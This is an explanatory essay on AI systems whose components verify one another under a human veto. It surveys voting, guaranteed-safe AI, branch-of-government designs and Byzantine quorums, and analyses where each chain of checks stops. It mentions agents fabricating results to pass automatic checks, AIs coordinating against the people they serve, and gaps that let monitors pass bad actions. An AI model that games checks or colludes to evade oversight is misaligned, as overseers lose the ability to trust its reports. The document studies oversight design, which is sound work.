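# AI systems whose components check one another under a human veto, and whether the checking ends in independent verification

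## How components can check one another under a human veto

A mutual-checking architecture is an AI system with several components, at least some of which verify one another's work. One component might draft a plan while another checks it against a set of rules, and a person can usually stop the system. The work is divided this way because nothing outside a single model could reject a bad result if that model planned an action, carried it out and judged the result, and because people can't read everything that a fast system produces. In *AI auditing AI*, Alan Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University, describes the usual layers of defence as a primary AI, an auditing AI and human oversight. He also asks who audits the auditor, and replies that at some point humans must remain in the loop. His reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a person who sees only what the components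 report may be no better able than they are to catch a mistake.

### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. When a pump company sends an invoice for €18,400, a planner proposes a payment, specifying the payee, account number, amount and date. An auditor checks the proposal against company policy, which requires that the payee and account appear in the supplier file, that the amount match a purchase order, and that no invoice be paid twice. If the auditor accepts, the payment software prepares a transfer, and a monitor compares it with the approved payment before the bank executes it. The auditor also inspects the monitor's logs for transfers let through without a comparison, and the monitor inspects the auditor's logs for approvals given without applying every rule. A finance officer may veto the payment.

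Commercial products already have some of these parts. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an agent that watches mailboxes for vendor invoices and presents drafts to human supervisors. The accounts payable assistant in SAP's *Autonomous Finance* coordinates separate agents that initiate payments, assess payment risk and match entries for clearing. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) traces the reason for splitting roles to human institutions, where auditors verify financial statements that other people prepared. The trade outlet PYMNTS warned in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that a company that hands email, procurement and payment systems to one AI can undo that separation and collapse "decades of financial controls into one identity".

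A component is a part of the system with its own role. It may be a model, a program or a set of rules. The auditor could well be a language model, since company policies are written in prose. The monitor can be a simple program that compares two account numbers.

A check accepts or rejects a stated claim based on stated evidence. The auditor checks the claim that the proposal conforms to policy, using the proposal, the supplier file and the purchase order as evidence. The monitor checks the narrower claim that the transfer matches the approved payment, and neither component checks whether the company owes the money.

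Some researchers define verification more strictly. In *VReAct*, a design for language-model agents, Afoud and Wu (2026) require that the verdict come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and that a controller enforce it so that the producer can't treat it as advice. They pair each check with one level of the specification, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose, and they cap the number of retries, after which the system must abstain. They also distinguish gates, which are ordinary program logic, from judges, which are models that answer questions no gate can handle. Gates give the same verdict every time but miss any error their rules don't express. A judge's verdict is binding because the controller enforces it, however reliable the model is. In their pilot of 47 runs, gates produced eight of the nine corrections, but the judges were the same small model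 that had done the work, so the pilot is weak evidence about what a separate judge could add.

The specification states what counts as correct or acceptable. The auditor's specification is company policy, and the monitor's is the payment the auditor approved. If the auditor approves a wrong account number, the monitor will therefore block every transfer except the one to that account.

A check can fail by passing something that is wrong (a false acceptance) or by blocking something that is right (a false rejection). Whether a verdict is false depends on the claim being checked. Suppose that last month a fraudster, posing as the pump supplier, persuaded a clerk to change the account number in the supplier file. The €18,400 invoice is a forgery that cites a real purchase order. The auditor finds the payee and the account in the file and the amount on the order, and accepts. The monitor finds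 that the transfer matches the approval, and both logs are in order. The auditor was right that the payment "conforms to policy", but the company cares about whether it "owes this money to the holder of this account", and on that claim the auditor's verdict was a false acceptance.

In this case, the record may contain nothing that looks odd. The record is everything the system's components can read: inputs, outputs, internal states and logs. A short phone call to the supplier could expose the fraud. The call would provide an outside reference, which is information that bears on the claim and does not come from the system being checked.

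A human veto, such as the finance officer's, is a person's power to stop an action or the whole system. An override also lets the person replace the system's decision with another. The EU's AI Act lists the two powers separately in its rule on human oversight of high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). One point requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and another requires that they be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

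A person with only a veto can correct false acceptances but not false rejections. If the auditor wrongly blocks an honest supplier's invoice, the officer's veto doesn't help, because the payment has already stopped. An officer with an override can release it, but can also release a payment that the auditor was right to block. Under a bare veto, payments the auditor approves also go out unless the officer intervenes, even when the officer is on holiday. Requiring a signature before any payment reverses that default, but every invoice then needs a signature.

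### Chains, panels and loops

Designers can connect checks in three basic ways, and large systems mix them.

In a chain, B checks A and C checks B. The auditor checks the planner's proposal, and the monitor checks the auditor, but only when it reads the auditor's log. A chain is easy to confuse with a sequence of steps. When the monitor compares a transfer with the approved payment, it acts after the auditor but assumes the auditor's verdict is correct, so the comparison does not check the auditor.

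The officer can apply the veto at any link in the chain. At the end of the chain, the officer reads the monitor's report on the auditor's report on the invoice, which is quick but reveals little about the invoice itself. If the officer instead reads the invoice and the proposal at the start of the chain, they do much of the work that the company bought the agent to do.

A panel has several checkers judge the same output, with a rule for combining their verdicts. The company could run three auditors on each proposal and pay when two accept. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes such a panel in a system for running materials simulations. A "critic committee" of two language models reads an agent's full history and votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. Malicious is for an agent that recognises its task has failed and fabricates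 results to get past the automatic checks. Both members are GPT-5 and read the same history, so the second reading may catch a slip in the first but adds no new evidence. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, describes the same weakness in larger groups, where several workers can inherit one wrong source and a large vote margin can then reflect a single mistake.

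When a panel of checkers votes, a human with a veto can review every case after the vote or only the cases where the checkers disagree. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, describe the second option as a way to avoid leaving the hard cases to the voting rule. They add that the reviewer must then be included in the calculation as one more component with its own probability of failure, which they did not measure. Escalating only disagreements leaves the human fewer cases to review, but it would not catch the forged invoice, because three auditors that consult the same altered supplier file will agree.

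In a loop, A and B check each other, as the auditor and the monitor do through their logs, so neither goes unchecked. But a loop has no last position where the officer would naturally fit, so the veto has to apply either to each payment the loop releases or to the loop as a whole. If it applies to the whole loop, stopping one bad payment also stops all the good ones. A loop is closed if its checks rest only on one another, with no outside reference. An officer who decides from the two logs alone doesn't open it, even though the officer's power comes from outside the loop, because everything the officer knows about the payment still comes from inside.

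### Older attempts to get reliability from unreliable parts

In 1834 the science writer Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", preferably working by different methods. Von Neumann supplied the mathematics in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 which were published in 1956. His basic construction feeds the same input to three copies of a machine and takes the majority answer. If each copy errs with probability η, and the copies err independently, then at least two of the three err with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 10%, this is 2.8%.

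The part that counts the votes can fail as well. If it does so with probability ε, the error of the whole becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

or about 3.7% when ε is 1%. Repeating the construction brings the error down further, towards a level slightly above ε, provided that ε is below one sixth. Above one sixth the output drifts towards a coin toss. (The rigorous version of the argument, which has to cover any network, needs ε below 0.73%.) However many copies one adds, a single output line "cannot be better than the reliability of this last neuron", in von Neumann's words. The lectures do offer an escape: carry every signal on a bundle of many lines and count it as a yes when nearly all of them are on. With large enough bundles the error can become as small as one likes. A payment agent can't take that route to the very end, because something has to turn the bundle into one decision to pay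 or not to pay.

Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently, but acknowledged that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to assume that their malfunctions depend on one another. Independence was a fair starting assumption for vacuum tubes, but it fails for copies of a program, which all have the same bugs. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes two responses from the 1970s. At Newcastle, in research that began in 1970, Brian Randell and colleagues developed recovery blocks, which run one version of a program, put its result to an acceptance test, and on failure restore the earlier state and try a different version. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, says the aim was to cope with leftover design errors rather than just the occasional hardware malfunction. At UCLA, from 1975, Avizienis had separate teams write the same program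 from one specification and took a consensus of the outputs.

Both methods are weak at the decision step. Avizienis notes that the acceptance test may itself contain design faults, that two versions can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it, and that a majority with the same error will win the vote. Ambiguities in the shared specification can lead teams that never communicate to make related mistakes. All of these problems also apply to the auditor and the monitor.

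Current AI systems generally can use the same kind of redundancy. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats majority voting among models, debate between them and the use of one model to judge another as forms of it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) is optimistic about the results. It claims that if n agents each err with probability p, the system's error rate is of the order of p raised to the power n/2, with the exponent rounded up. It reports a fall from 50,000 defects per million to 3.4, with up to 13 agents. But the exponent comes from multiplying the agents' error probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent.

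Tunctürk and colleagues tested majority voting among three models on a task with known answers, reading hazard statements from saved European Chemicals Agency pages. On substances with two or more statements, the best model failed in 0 of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting therefore protected well against a bad model but was not clearly better than using the best model alone. The study covered only nine substances, so the exact rates are tentative. They also calculate that a voting step that failed 5% of the time would remove most of the vote's advantage over the middle model. Von Neumann identified the same problem with a network's last neuron, whose errors nothing later corrects.

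All of this work is mainly about parts that fail by accident. AI safety researchers also worry about parts that deceive. The usual statement of the hope that AI systems can check one another despite this is Holden Karnofsky's December 2022 Cold Takes post, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. It proposed "AI checks and balances", in which people would use some AI systems to critique, supervise and audit others, so that human interests could win out even if no single system was safe on its own. The auditing systems would be rewarded differently from the systems they audit. For example, one model might be trained to give answers that people rate highly, and another to find convincing reasons why a highly rated answer is misleading.

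Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old heir must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company and some of the applicants are crooks. If the applicants criticise one another, the child may need only to "verify basic factual claims" to find the best one. Karnofsky says this approach could fail with AIs if they coordinate against the people they serve, or if their argument becomes too hard for a human to referee. The analogy also requires that the child can learn the basic facts without relying on the applicants.

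### Where the checking stops

Two questions apply to any system whose components check one another. Does every chain of checks end in a last check that people rely on without checking it further? And is that last check independent of the system being checked?

In a working company the checking nearly always ends, if only because the payment eventually goes out. Whether it ends in independent verification is a harder question, and adding checkers doesn't obviously help. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a tower of AIs supervising AIs has an uncertified level at the top, whatever its finite height. *Pramana* (2026) finds a practical version of this problem in testing model judges, which requires either known answers or a stronger judge that needs testing too. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) allows that a hierarchy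 of evaluators may well be finite, but argues that "what fails is not length but grounding".

"Independent" has several meanings in this literature. The value of a further check depends on whether its errors are independent of those of the earlier checks. Two checks are independent in this sense if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. A finance officer who reads both logs and approves the €18,400 payment is an endpoint, but will probably be wrong whenever the logs are clean and the invoice is forged. An officer who phones the supplier is much more likely to catch the forgery, unless the phone number comes from the supplier file that the fraudster got the clerk to change.

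## What each component verifies in published designs

The forged pump invoice got through because no component checked whether the company owed the money. Published designs can have the same kind of gap, and labels such as "judiciary" or "verifier" can hide it. Finding it requires knowing what each component reads, which claim it verifies from that evidence, what checks the component, and where a person can step in.

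### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts three components around an AI agent. The world model is a mathematical description of how the agent's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the model's terms. The verifier takes the model, the specification, and either the agent or its proposed output, and tries to produce a proof or a numerical bound showing that the agent meets the specification. The agent's proposed outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

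The verifier uses the world model to check claims about outcomes. A program that compares a payment with a supplier file can only check the agent's output against its input. To check that the company pays the people it owes, a verifier also needs a model of how account numbers get into the file and what can make them wrong.

That model can include fraud without predicting it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for Bayesian uncertainty, where modellers can put probabilities on the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can only list them. If the model lists "someone tricked a clerk into changing the account" as a possibility, the verifier has to show that the payment is safe in that case too. It can't do this for the forged invoice unless the agent's plan includes a further step, such as a call to the number on an old paper contract. But if the modellers assume that the file is always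 right, the verifier can prove the payment safe even though the money goes to the fraudster.

A lot therefore depends on who checks the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked:

- World models run from level 0, with no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A black-box simulator is level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are level 3.
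- Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in all contexts.
- Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is level 10. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

An untrusted AI can search for the proof because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. A person who understands that code can rely on the proof without reading it. People must still read the specification and the world model, both of which could be very large.

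Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the verifier proves that the agent is safe over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the agent will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand.

People have most of their influence before deployment, when they set the acceptable risk (ideally by collective deliberation) and audit the models. During operation, a monitor compares incoming observations with the world model's predictions. If the two diverge, the system switches off the main controller and hands over to a simpler backup, because some systems, such as a self-driving car in traffic, can't just stop. The monitor's observations come from the world, which gives it a reference outside the model it checks.

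*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper without experiments. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build a version of the design. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper" in which AI would do most of the work. Differently fine-tuned copies of a frontier model would help write the world model, search for proofs and train the agent. A mistake common to all the copies could then enter both the world model and the agent. To guard against this, a formally verified proof checker would reject any invalid proof, and teams of humans would audit the mathematical models, the "root of trust" for everything else. Groups of stakeholders would decide whether each deployment went ahead.

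ARIA has since dropped the machine-learning part of the plan, and the complete gatekeeper has not been built. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models were improving so fast that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. The second version of the programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that £18 million went to verification tools instead and that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The human role is much the same in the new plan. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

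### Three branches that check the tone of a text

Other designs are modelled on branches of government. In *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025), a language model is the executive and writes the text. A component called DIKE is the legislature. It identifies the emotions the text expresses and places the text on a scale of tone, which for love letters has seven steps from despair to joyful affection. Administrators decide which steps are acceptable, and DIKE proposes a rewrite of any text that falls outside them.

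ERIS, the judiciary, reads DIKE's proposal and argues against it, claiming, for example, that the rewrite amounts to censorship or that the text would be unremarkable in another culture. They debate in rounds, with a "contentiousness" setting in their prompts that starts at 90% and is divided by 1.2 each time, which gives twelve rounds before it drops below 10%. The system rewrites the text if they agree and passes the case to human moderators if they reach an impasse, so people see only the cases on which the two components disagree.

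DIKE verifies only that the tone of a text falls within the permitted range. In Chang's worked example, the input is a complaint that immigrants are flooding in and stealing jobs, with a figure of more than 500,000 illegal entries in the past year. DIKE's revision is calmer and keeps the figure. No component in the example checks whether the figure is true, and neither DIKE's role nor ERIS's calls for such a check.

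The test covers only part of the design. Chang had planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Google's Gemini refused to process it, so the data were love letters and poems. On 24 test letters, DIKE was 11.3 percentage points more accurate at classifying tone than GPT-4 without training examples, a difference of about three letters. The correct answer for each letter was an average of ratings by GPT-4, Gemini and five university students. GPT-4 had also produced the rewritten letters and emotion labels from which DIKE learned, so it helped both to build the checker and to set the standard by which the two were compared. With so few letters and so much overlap, the result is weak evidence of DIKE's accuracy on other material.

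Chang gives no figures for the exchange between DIKE and ERIS. To judge the checks and balances, one would need to know how often ERIS corrects a mistake by DIKE, how often it causes DIKE to abandon a sound decision, and how many cases reach the moderators.

### Legislators, executors and adjudicators

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) criticizes existing multi-agent systems for letting one agent plan, act and evaluate its own work, and proposes three branches to control agents' actions. The legislation branch writes the limits of each task into smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers). The execution branch does the work inside secure hardware enclaves that can attest which code ran in them. The adjudication branch checks the results and signed logs for anomalies, and must verify an output before anyone can use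 it. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", which decides them through rules on the blockchain.

Attestation is good evidence that the approved code ran, and a signed log is good evidence that nobody altered the record afterwards. Neither shows whether the contract's instructions were right. If those instructions are to pay the account in the supplier file, the forged invoice leads to a correct execution and a flawless log. To catch the forgery, the adjudicators would need information from outside the log. Ruan illustrates the design with a cross-border financial settlement, traced step by step from the client's request to the final payment. The case study shows how the branches fit together, but because it is a design exercise, it can't show how often they catch errors.

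Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, develop the idea for agents that belong to different owners. Agents legislate, software executes and humans adjudicate. The agents propose rules and vote on them. One of several "clerk" agents, which come with the system and have no vote, turns the result into a smart contract. A validation step then tests the contract against four criteria. Ruan and Zhang conclude that unconstitutional legislation is "impossible, not merely punishable". This is true only if the four criteria cover everything the constitution forbids and the validation step never accepts a contract that fails them.

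Once a contract is in force, agents compete to supply the software that fulfils it. The software must commit its record before evaluation begins, so nobody can invent one later. Two automatic scorers look for anomalies, and another step cross-checks the evidence of progress before payment. If the scorers find something suspicious, the system can freeze the work without waiting for a person.

Each branch has limited information. The legislators see performance data but not the internal state of the software. The executors see the terms of a contract but not the debate that led to it. The human adjudicators see the audit trail and the voting record, but can't give orders to the other branches. They can change the foundational contracts, which no agent can change, set parameters such as the threshold for a freeze, and penalise an agent's owner, since every agent can be traced to a responsible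 person.

That chain of ownership gives owners a reason to care what their agents do but less help in finding out. Ruan and Zhang define inspectability as the share of connections between services that a person can see, so someone who can see 50 out of 200 has an inspectability of 0.25. AgentCity raises the share to 1 by recording every connection on a public ledger, but Ruan and Zhang point out that the inside of each service stays hidden. An adjudicator could therefore learn that the payment service consulted the supplier file without learning that the file was wrong.

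The clerks are another weak point. One of them prepares the legislators' evidence briefings, and a misleading briefing could affect every later vote. People can audit and sanction the clerks, but Ruan and Zhang leave analysis of hostile clerks to future work.

Unlike Ruan's first design, AgentCity comes with a pre-registered experiment, in which between 50 and 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources and produce goods together. The experiment tests whether the agents divide up the work, make their own rules and stay aligned with their owners, and whether the governance still works as the number of agents grows. Success on these measures would be evidence of cooperation, but it would not show how often the validation step or the adjudicators pass something they should have stopped.

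### Permission for every act

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies a separation of powers to the IT of a large company. Its seven-layer model, AAM/5C, requires the same sequence for every autonomous act. The orchestration layer (L4) proposes the act, the governance layer (L6) decides whether policy allows it, and the security layer (L5) issues a token for it. An enforcement point verifies the token before the target system carries out the act. L4 may reason with a language model, but L6 applies explicit rules. Goujon writes one such rule, for a price change, in Rego, a programming language for policies.

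Goujon is unusually careful to label each important statement as guaranteed by construction, argued, targeted or measured, but nothing in the book is labelled "measured". The main guarantee by construction is that every act an enforcement point admits carries a verified token or a similar bounded permission. It holds if a correct enforcement point sits on every path to execution, the cryptographic keys are intact, and the system executes the same act that it verified. The guarantee covers only permission, so the forged invoice could still have a valid token.

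The statement about the separation of powers has the weaker label "argued". The statement is that no layer other than L6 can *alone* widen the range of authorised acts, as long as intact components attest L6's inputs. The word "alone" is the non-collusion condition, so the statement doesn't cover, for example, the token-issuing layer and the enforcement point failing together. A fault in software that both use would be enough to cause this, even without collusion.

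L6 is also an exception to the statement. If L6 wrongly allows a payment, L5 issues a token for it and the enforcement point finds the token valid. The later steps confirm that L6 made the decision but don't recheck whether it was right, so policy checking ends at L6. Its inputs need attestation for the same reason, but attestation can only verify the component that supplied the data. A healthy database will still supply an account number that a fraudster got a clerk to enter.

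People write the policies. Goujon also plans to refer cases to a person when they exceed set thresholds of risk and amount, but leaves calibrating those thresholds to future work. The system's targets include fixing incidents in under a minute and having agents reach agreement within half a second in 95% of cases. At that speed, a person can veto a rule in advance but will seldom be able to veto a single act. AAM/5C, too, has not been built.

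### Limits on what each checker can read

*Artificial Organisations* describes a working system for writing documents and gives the clearest rules about which agent reads what. The Composer reads the source material and writes a draft. The Corroborator reads both and checks whether the sources support the draft's claims. If they do, the Critic reads the draft and the assignment, but not the sources, and scores the argument from 0 to 100 for completeness and clarity. A score of 85 is normally enough. Otherwise, the draft returns to the Composer with comments.

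The Critic can't see the sources because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft never presents it. The system enforces this in code by giving the Critic no function for retrieving the sources, so no instruction can make it retrieve them.

Because of this separation, the Critic can't detect an invented claim that the Corroborator passes, so only the user can catch it. The Corroborator can't detect a false source either, because it compares the draft with the same documents the Composer used. It can also reject true claims that those documents don't support. While the system's own documentation was being written, the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row as "fabricated". Some of the features in those drafts did exist, but the documents it had been given didn't describe them. Better documentation solved the problem without any change to the system.

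Between January and February 2026 the system handled 474 writing tasks. The Corroborator gave 733 verdicts, 381 of them (52%) "fabricated" and 352 "substantiated". *Artificial Organisations* takes this near-even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but it isn't evidence of that, since random verdicts would produce a similar split. Someone else would have to read a sample of the drafts against their sources to estimate the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

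The reported improvement has a similar weakness, because the Critic provides both the comments and the score. In the 98 projects with complete, scored review cycles, the score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and the last draft. That gain may come partly from real improvement and partly from drafts that suit the Critic better. The study did not compare the system with a single agent, or with a Critic that could read the sources. All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, so a tendency those models share could affect the writer and both reviewers.

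In a more encouraging case, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only the transcript of a web search, with titles and snippets. The Corroborator rejected the Composer's first draft, which invented themes, and its second, which asked for clarification without delivering anything. The third draft, a bare list of the papers, passed the Corroborator, but the Critic scored it 28. The fourth draft refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, which scored 85, and a more developed refusal scored 92. The two reviewers seem to have caught different failures. However, the system was writing a paper about this kind of behaviour at the time and had access to the theory, so the cause is hard to isolate.

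Users did far more in this design than the person does in the others. They set the task, supplied the sources, reviewed the output and decided whether to finish or abandon a project. The results therefore come from a supervised system and don't show how well the three agents would check one another without supervision.

### Votes among modules with the same task

Another approach is to give every component the same job. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) takes this idea from distributed computing. A Byzantine fault is any failure of a component, including one where it sends different answers to different components. In this design, several AI modules receive the same input and each proposes an action. They then exchange messages until enough of them agree on one proposal.

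To tolerate f faulty modules, the system needs at least 3f + 1 modules, and 2f + 1 of them must agree. The reasoning is short. Up to f modules may never answer, so the system has to be able to decide with the other 2f + 1. Any two groups of that size, drawn from 3f + 1 modules, have at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members in common. At most f of those are faulty, so at least one correct module belongs to both groups. A correct module doesn't back two conflicting proposals, so the system can't approve both. For one faulty module this means four modules and a quorum of three.

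The quorum has to grow with the number of modules. With five modules, two groups of three may share only one member, which could be the faulty one. Five modules therefore need a quorum of four, although deVadoss and Artzt don't choose between three and four in their five-module example.

The rule assumes that no more than f modules are faulty at the same time. DeVadoss and Artzt write that the guarantee is void if one design flaw can affect more than f of them. They recommend modules with different architectures, training data, hardware and vendors. As a precedent, they cite the Space Shuttle, which had four computers with the same software and a fifth with software written by another team. Diversity makes a common flaw less likely, but f remains an assumption that the vote can't confirm.

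Within that assumption, the quorum shows that enough modules agree on an action, but not that the action is right. In one example, four of a car's five modules identify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag and one identifies it as a person. The car drives on, which is right because the example stipulates that the object is a bag. The same votes would make the car drive on if the object were a person. Unlike the components of the other designs, the modules don't inspect one another's reasons. Each assesses the road (or its own sensor's data), and the quorum compares their conclusions. Different kinds of sensors can give the system several separate views of the world, which four auditors working from one supplier file wouldn't have.

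deVadoss and Artzt report no experiment. They see little room for a person at run time in fully autonomous systems, where decisions take a fraction of a second. For slower decisions they suggest that a person could join the vote or review cases with high stakes, and they leave the details to future research. Protection against one faulty module already takes about four times the computation.

### One check for each level, or one review of the whole

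VReAct, the design by Afoud and Wu, has no redundancy of this kind because each level of the specification has its own verifier. The auditor and the monitor at the company with the pump supplier divide their work in much the same way. Each lower verifier assumes the level above is correct, so an error wrongly accepted at the top carries through to every level below. The pilot is too small to show how often this happens.

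Internal review of an agent's plan is a simpler arrangement, in which a separate reviewer reads the whole plan before the agent acts, when a veto causes little disruption. The reviewer isn't confined to one level and might object that the plan pursues the wrong goal. But it relies on the planner's account of the situation and will share any false belief in it unless it can check other sources. The critic committee in the framework for materials simulations does a similar review, but only after the agent has done the work. It can notice a fabricated result that doesn't fit the agent's history, but would have trouble detecting one that does.

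### The designs side by side

A † marks a component whose work only other components check, unless a case goes to a person. Guaranteed Safe AI as a complete system, Ruan's three branches, AAM/5C and the Byzantine design have been proposed but not built.

| Design | Component | Claim verified | Evidence used | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Agent † | None; it proposes outputs | Its task and inputs | Can refuse deployment |
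| | World model and specification | None; they define effects and limits | Scientific knowledge, data, stakeholders' aims | Audits both and sets the acceptable risk |
| | Verifier | The agent meets the specification, given the world model | Agent or output, world model, specification | Can inspect the short program that checks proofs |
| | Run-time monitor | The world still fits the model | New observations | None at that moment; a backup takes over |
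| Chang's three branches | Language model † | None; it writes the text | The user's request | None before an impasse |
| | DIKE † | The tone is within the permitted range | The text and its emotional profile | Administrators set the range |
| | ERIS † | DIKE's correction suits the context | DIKE's proposal and arguments | Moderators decide an impasse |
| Ruan's three branches | Legislation | None; it sets the limits of the task | The aims of the task | Contributes to the norms |
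| | Execution † | The approved code ran | Hardware attestation | None before a dispute |
| | Adjudication | The output is fit for release | Output and signed logs | Disputes go to the Judicial DAO |
| AgentCity | Legislating agents † | None; they write the rules | Performance data and briefings | Sets the foundational contracts |
| | Validation step | A new contract meets four criteria | Contract and higher rules | Can audit and sanction the clerks |
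| | Executing software † | None; it does the work | Terms of the contract | Owners answer for their agents |
| | Automatic scorers | The work shows no anomaly | Committed record of the work | Adjudicates, and sets the threshold for a freeze |
| AAM/5C | L4 † | None; it proposes an act | The state of the IT system | Receives cases above a threshold (planned) |
| | L6 | Policy allows the act | Policy and attested inputs | Writes the policy |
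| | L5 † | None; it issues the token | L6's decision | None for a single act |
| | Enforcement point | The act has a valid token | Token and cryptographic keys | None for a single act |
| *Artificial Organisations* | Composer | None; it writes the draft | Sources, assignment, comments | Supplies the sources and reviews the output |
| | Corroborator | The sources support the draft | Draft and sources | Is the only check on a false acceptance |
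| | Critic | The argument is complete and clear | Draft and assignment, no sources | Decides whether to finish or abandon |
| Byzantine fault tolerance | Each module † | Its own answer fits the input | The common input or its own sensor | May join slow, high-stakes decisions (suggested) |
| | Quorum | At least 2f + 1 of 3f + 1 modules agree | The modules' votes | As above |
| VReAct | Producing model † | None; it does the task | The task | None in the verdict |
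| | One verifier per level | The work meets that level of the specification | The work and that level | None in the verdict |
| Critic committee | Working agent † | None; it runs the simulation | The task and its tools | None in the vote |
| | Two GPT-5 critics | The work is sound and not fabricated | The agent's full history | None in the vote |

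## What makes one check independent of another

These systems keep their components apart in different ways. *Artificial Organisations* hides the sources from the Critic, deVadoss and Artzt want modules from different vendors, and AgentCity leaves adjudication to people. A designer could call any of these independence, but not all of them would help with the forged pump invoice.

### Five senses of the word

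What a company needs from a second check is that its errors are unrelated to those of the first, once the truth of the claim is fixed. The word "independent" can also refer to four other things, which people often use as signs of unrelated errors:

- Two checks use different evidence if they get their information from different sources, such as a supplier file and a phone call.
- They have different origins if they differ in training data, model family or developer.
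- A check is free from influence if the component it checks can't affect how it reaches its verdict, except through the work under review.
- Two checks are organisationally separate if different bodies run them, with their own management and money.

Each of the five senses of independence can hold without the others. Suppose the company compares account numbers on two identical chips, and the second chip gets its input from the first. If the only faults are random hardware glitches, the errors are unrelated, even though the chips share their evidence, design and owner, and the first could in principle corrupt the second's input. A check can also use different evidence without being independent in any other sense. An auditor model might approve the invoice from the supplier file, then read the delivery note in the same conversation to check its own verdict. The note is new evidence, but the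 model reads it with its first answer in view and may explain away a mismatch.

An auditor from another developer has a different origin, but if it reads only the planner's log, it will accept the false account number too. A second copy of the original auditor is free from the first one's influence if it sees nothing the first one wrote, but it may still make the same mistake with the same supplier file. If the company hires an accounting firm that runs the same model on the same documents, with the first verdict attached, the check is independent only in that a separate organisation performs it.

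*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a similar argument about software security. Under a long-standing engineering standard, the people who verify a system should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the people who build it. Two organisations can meet that standard while licensing the same model, and so may share its blind spots. Ghanem lists six things that two components can have in common: training data; model lineage; training procedure and vendor; tools and context; the method of checking; and what they check against. Changing the vendor changes only some of these, because models from different vendors may have learned from much the same public text and code.

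Ghanem also treats independence as a property of a pair of components. An accountant may be independent of the auditor when examining the invoice first, but probably isn't after reading the auditor's verdict. One can test a pair by comparing how often the checker misses the other component's errors with how often it misses errors from elsewhere. If it misses the other component's errors more often, the two are not independent.

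A check can be free from influence without being completely isolated. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves this for autonomous systems in which a safety layer guards a machine-learning layer. The safety layer can use some of the machine-learning layer's outputs and keep its guarantee, if those outputs come from functions independent of the one it guards. In the payment system, the monitor could safely use the planner's currency converter to read an amount, if the converter had no part in choosing the account.

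### Programs by people who worked apart

Checks can have related errors even when they have different origins, don't influence one another and belong to separate organisations. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether separately written programs fail independently, the assumption behind Avizienis's voting method.

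Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared each program's 241 results per test with those of a reference program.

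Six of the 27 programs never failed, and another 17 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that this would have happened only about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Similar teaching at one university doesn't explain these shared faults, because in the preliminary analysis every one involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the computer's limited precision. Others tested for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

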